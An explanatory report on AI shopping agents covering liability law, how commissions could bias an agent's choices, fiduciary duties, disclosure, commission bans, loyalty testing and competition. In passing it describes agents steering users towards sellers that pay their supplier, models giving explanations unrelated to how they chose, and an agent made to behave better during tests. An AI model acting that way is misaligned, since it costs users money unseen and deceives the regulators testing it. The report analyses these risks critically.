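Governments mostly dealt with responsibility in general and left the question of who pays to existing law. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January, advises organisations to limit what their agents can do, make named people meaningfully responsible for them, add technical controls, and tell users what they have to do themselves. The framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. Following it would have helped the family's supplier prevent the mistakes, but it doesn't entitle the family to a refund.

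Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January, a company or person that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in court that the AI caused the harm by itself. This would stop an airline from repeating Air Canada's argument. The family would still need a legal ground for their claim, and the supplier could still argue that its terms make the family bear the loss. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but dropped it in 2025.

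According to Fortune, the AI AGENT Act, the US Senate bill on standards for agents, would create a category of "custodial user agent". Such an agent's authority would have to be transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and the agent would generally have to record its actions in real time. These records would make it much easier to show that the family had asked for a different weekend.

The August ruling that Perplexity's shopping assistant was its user's tool may make it slightly harder to claim against sellers. The ruling concerned hacking law, so a later court need not apply its reasoning to purchases, but a seller could cite it to argue that an agent's purchases count as its user's own.

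Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has gone further towards rules for agents that handle money. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November it updated its guidance for technology companies whose agents may be providing regulated financial services (PYMNTS, *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity*, 2026). A company that needs the regulator's permission has to meet its standards for treating customers, which could matter more to a family than the wording of the supplier's terms.

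The most direct official challenge over losses came in December from California, which is examining whether major banks unfairly make customers who let AI agents into their accounts pay for losses, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A bank can argue that it didn't choose the agent and cannot see its instructions. Customers can answer that such terms might deny them a refund even when a criminal has taken control of the agent. If California forces banks to accept more of these losses, they may shut agents out. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported in November that major banks were already moving to do so.

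## How can an agent be kept loyal to its user?

An agent is most likely to stay loyal if its supplier earns the same whichever product the agent picks. But many users pay nothing for their agents, and Meta, whose agent placed the most orders in Forter's count, plans to take a commission from sellers.

Rules about losses mainly help people who know something went wrong. If an agent buys a runner decent shoes that cost £5 more than an equally good pair, she will probably never find out, so she won't know to complain.

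### Who pays the suppliers

On 21 October Zuckerberg said that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse, its personal AI agent, helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). In a Nikkei interview published two days later, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said that Muse carries no advertisements and that Meta has no plans to add them (李, *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*). Meta has not disclosed the commission rate, when the fee will start or which merchants will pay it. Muse also has paid plans at $20 and $100 a month (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*).

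| Agent | What users pay | What sellers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | Nothing, $20 or $100 a month | A planned commission on sales |
| OpenAI's Dots | A ChatGPT subscription, from $20 a month | No share of purchases for now, though OpenAI sells advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Amazon's Rufus | Nothing | Selling fees and advertising across Amazon's shop |

Muse has no ads, which is a departure for Meta, a company that gets more than 95% of its revenue from advertising. But Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more money per user than Meta's apps do. If most people stay on the free plan, much of that money will have to come from businesses.

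Google is under pressure too. Webster (2026) writes in *Google’s Next Big Bet Is a Business It’s Never Won* that Google earns less per search from its AI, and that its plan to fix this relies on a kind of business it has never succeeded in. Google's history is also a reason not to rely on a company's current plans. In 1998 its founders warned that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users, and two years later Google began selling advertisements.

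Subscriptions create a smaller conflict of interest. A supplier that charges a fixed monthly fee saves money when its agent does less computation, and some agents make worse choices when they do less.

### How a commission changes a choice

Suppose an agent ranks products by this score:

**score = benefit to the user + w × commission to the supplier**

A loyal agent has a *w* of zero. Suppose one pair of shoes is worth £20 more to the runner than it costs, and the shop pays no commission. Another pair is worth £17 more than it costs, and its shop pays a £5 commission. The agent will choose the second pair if *w* is above 0.6. The runner loses £3, which she is unlikely to notice, and the supplier gains £5. Over a million such purchases, users lose £3 million.

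Nobody has to set *w* deliberately. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns about agents that optimise for completed sales or other commercial goals. If a supplier keeps adjusting its agent to raise revenue, the agent may come to favour the shops that pay the supplier.

Charging every shop the same percentage commission would remove the reason to favour one shop over another. But at 5%, the supplier would earn £6 on a £120 pair of shoes and £4.50 on a £90 pair, so it would still gain if the runner bought the more expensive pair. It would earn nothing if the agent told her that her old pair would last another 200 kilometres.

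Shops can also influence the choice before the agent makes it. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Even a perfectly loyal agent would still be choosing the best product from the shop's list. It could protect its user by comparing several shops, if they gave it access.

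### Borrowed agents and your own

Shahidi and colleagues set out the trade-offs between the "bowling-shoe" agents that platforms lend their visitors and the "bring-your-own" agents that people take from site to site:

| | "Bowling-shoe" agent | "Bring-your-own" agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The platform where the sale happens | The user, or a company outside the sale |
| Advantages | Easy to start using, and has the platform's own data and tools | Compares platforms, and keeps the user's preferences as she moves between them |
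| Disadvantages | May favour the platform's interests, and is hard to inspect or use elsewhere | Platforms may slow it down or block it, and the user may have to pay for it |

They also distinguish generalist agents from specialists. A platform's own specialist is likely to perform best on that platform, but it also carries the highest risk of steering the user. So the runner may get the most expert help with Amazon from the agent with the strongest reason to keep her there. One of the researchers works for Amazon, though this warning does not favor the company.

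Muse is hard to place in either column. When it buys from Walmart, it is a bring-your-own agent, because Walmart doesn't run it. But Meta also supplies service agents to more than a million businesses on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*. If the runner's Muse bargained with one of those, Meta would be supplying the agents on both sides and perhaps taking a commission.

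Bringing one's own agent is therefore not enough to make it loyal. Shahidi and colleagues expect few people to create their own models, so nearly everyone will depend on a company. A more determined user could run open-source agent software on her own computer and pay for a model by usage. The software would earn no commission, and she could read its instructions and change models whenever she liked. This can remove the conflict over money, but the agent could still choose poorly. It would still have the model's biases, such as favoring products that have a badge or appear at the top of the page.

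### What human agents owe

The law has long dealt with people who are supposed to act for someone else but have reasons not to. A human agent has a fiduciary duty, which means an obligation to put the principal's interests first. Kolt sets out what this involves in American law. The agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts she would want to know, and must avoid four kinds of disloyalty. The shopping equivalents are illustrations:

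| A human agent must not | A shopping agent's supplier might |
|---|---|
| Profit from the principal's transactions | Take commission from the shop |
| Help the other side | Supply the seller's agent too |
| Compete with the principal | Buy the last cheap concert tickets to resell |
| Use her confidential information for itself or others | Tell sellers her budget |

A principal can generally agree to such things if the agent first tells her the relevant facts. Financial firms face more specific rules. In the United States, an investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty. A stockbroker must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when recommending an investment, but may earn a commission if the firm discloses the conflict and takes steps to limit it.

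It's uncertain whether the supplier of a shopping agent owes the user any duty of loyalty. In August 2025 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders did not owe those customers such a duty. The court reasoned that the dealers were plainly selling cars for their own profit. One buyer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the hidden commission was 55% of the total charge for his loan.

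An AI company would find it harder to say that it was only selling something. In The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026), a Meta executive says the aim of Muse is AI that remembers what matters to its users and helps them achieve their goals. A user who reads that could reasonably expect the agent to act in her interest.

### What fails on software

Kolt argues that the duties of loyalty, disclosure and confidentiality are useful standards for designing AI agents, but that the usual ways of enforcing them suit people better than software.

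- **Rewards.** A company can give its chief executive shares so that both gain when it does well. Software doesn't want money. A developer could make it want some, but it would then have interests of its own that might conflict with its user's.
- **Monitoring.** People can't keep a close watch on agents that act so fast and on such a scale.
- **Punishment.** Prison and disgrace deter software no more than damages do. A user can dismiss an agent, but that may be costly if she has come to depend on it.

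These failures matter less for commissions, because the company that earns them does want money and can lose its reputation. Regulators can fine it like any other company. Kolt's objection is stronger for mistakes caused by incompetence, such as misreading a size chart, since neither loyalty nor the threat of punishment will improve an agent that can't do the task.

A human agent's duty to reveal what she knows is also harder to apply to an AI agent, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. Making the company disclose its commissions is easier, because those are in its accounts.

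### Telling users who pays

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The CMA recommends training agents to disclose their limitations, incentives and affiliations clearly. In the United States, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told search engines in 2002 to mark paid results. In 2020 the FTC acted against LendEDU, a comparison site that had called its rankings of financial products objective while selling places in them. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000.

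The main objection to disclosure is that a user who knows about a commission still doesn't know how much it changed the agent's choice. Disclosure can even make advice more biased. In an experiment published in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

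A better notice would show the runner what the commission might be costing her: "This shop pays us £5. The best pair from a shop that pays us nothing costs £3 less." Even this notice wouldn't help someone who had left a standing instruction and wasn't looking at the screen.

### Banning payments from sellers

A ban on commissions would remove the conflict of interest rather than just disclose it. At the end of 2012 Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on new retail investments, so they had to charge their customers openly. Many people with small savings then found advice too expensive.

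Free agents could go the same way. At a hypothetical commission of 5%, an agent order of $218, Forter's average for November, would bring in about $11. A user would have to spend $400 a month through her agent for the commissions to match the price of the $20 plan. Most people who spend less than that would pay more under a subscription, or settle for a weaker agent that gets them worse deals. But sellers will recover at least part of the commission through their prices, so people who use free agents will still pay some of it, and people who don't use agents may too.

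A ban on commissions could also favour the wrong agents. Amazon profits when Rufus, its shopping assistant, recommends Amazon's own goods, even though no one pays a commission. A ban that covered only payments from other companies would therefore hurt independent agents without affecting those that sellers run themselves.

One compromise is a fixed fee per order, the same for every seller and every product. The supplier would then gain nothing from choosing a particular shop or a more expensive pair of shoes, although it would still prefer that the runner bought something. But a $1 fee that is trivial on a flight would be prohibitive on a $3 tube of toothpaste.

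### A legal duty of loyalty

British consumer law already gives users some protection against disloyal agents. When Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) stated that suppliers must treat people fairly, protect their customers' interests appropriately and act in good faith. The way they present an agent must match how it works. The CMA considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer or mislead people in ways that harm their economic interests. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the regulator's new direct enforcement powers cover the conduct of AI agents as well as people. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

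The CMA had talked to Meta for several weeks before the launch, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA didn't say what had changed. It is still reviewing how Muse works in practice, and has set up a form for users to report their experiences. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the four British regulators expect of firms that launch personal agents.

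Protecting customers' interests "appropriately" still falls short of putting those interests first. A statutory duty could require a supplier to rank products solely by what suits the user. But judges would have to decide what suited her, and she may not have known herself. If she asked for comfortable shoes at a fair price, several pairs would qualify, and the supplier could nearly always find a respectable reason for choosing the pair it profited from.

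Kolt discusses making such a duty easier to enforce by presuming disloyalty unless the agent can explain how its actions served the user. That would help a regulator more than a runner, who won't sue over £3. AI models can also produce convincing explanations that have little to do with how they made a choice, so a record of the options, prices and commissions would be better evidence.

### Testing for loyalty

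An outside tester could measure how much commissions steer an agent's choices by giving it the same request and the same products many times, changing only which seller pays a commission. A loyal agent would choose a given product just as often whether or not its seller paid.

Suppose an agent picks a certain pair of shoes 50% of the time when the shop pays nothing and 56% of the time when the shop pays. A user who buys shoes twice a year could never detect this. A tester would need roughly 1,100 runs with payment and 1,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Software can easily do that many runs, though they would be tedious for a person. The experiments on badges and page position already work much like this.

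Only the supplier can switch commissions on and off. An outsider could compare an agent's choices before and after a shop joined the commission scheme, but the shop might change its prices at the same time. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand a test version of the agent. The supplier might make its agent behave better during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Comparing test results with records of real purchases would make this cheating harder to hide.

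### Leaving for a more loyal agent

Competition would keep agents loyal if people could tell which ones were loyal. Anthropic's employees generally didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices, and a loyal agent's advantage may be just as hard to see. A supplier that refuses commissions has to charge its users, so its agent looks expensive beside a free one. Published test results would help the supplier show customers what they were getting for their money.

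Switching agents also has to be easy. The CMA warns that people may be unable to move their data, their preferences or an agent's "memory" to a competitor. If an agent has spent two years learning the runner's taste in shoes, she may tolerate slight disloyalty to avoid starting again with another.

Competition law can deal with some of the worst cases. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* lists agents that favour their supplier's own services as a possible abuse of dominance under British law, and rates the legal risk as high. But the prohibition applies only to dominant companies. Meta's Muse had 5.2 million daily users at the end of November, The Media Leader reports, which is probably not enough to make Meta dominant in shopping agents.

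More competition between agents and shops won't necessarily reduce what sellers pay. In *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?*, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) argue that AI assistants can threaten Amazon's profits without warehouses, by becoming the place where people decide what to buy. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. If they are right, sellers may pay Meta or OpenAI for the attention they now buy from Amazon, and the runner's agent will have the same reason to favour those who pay.
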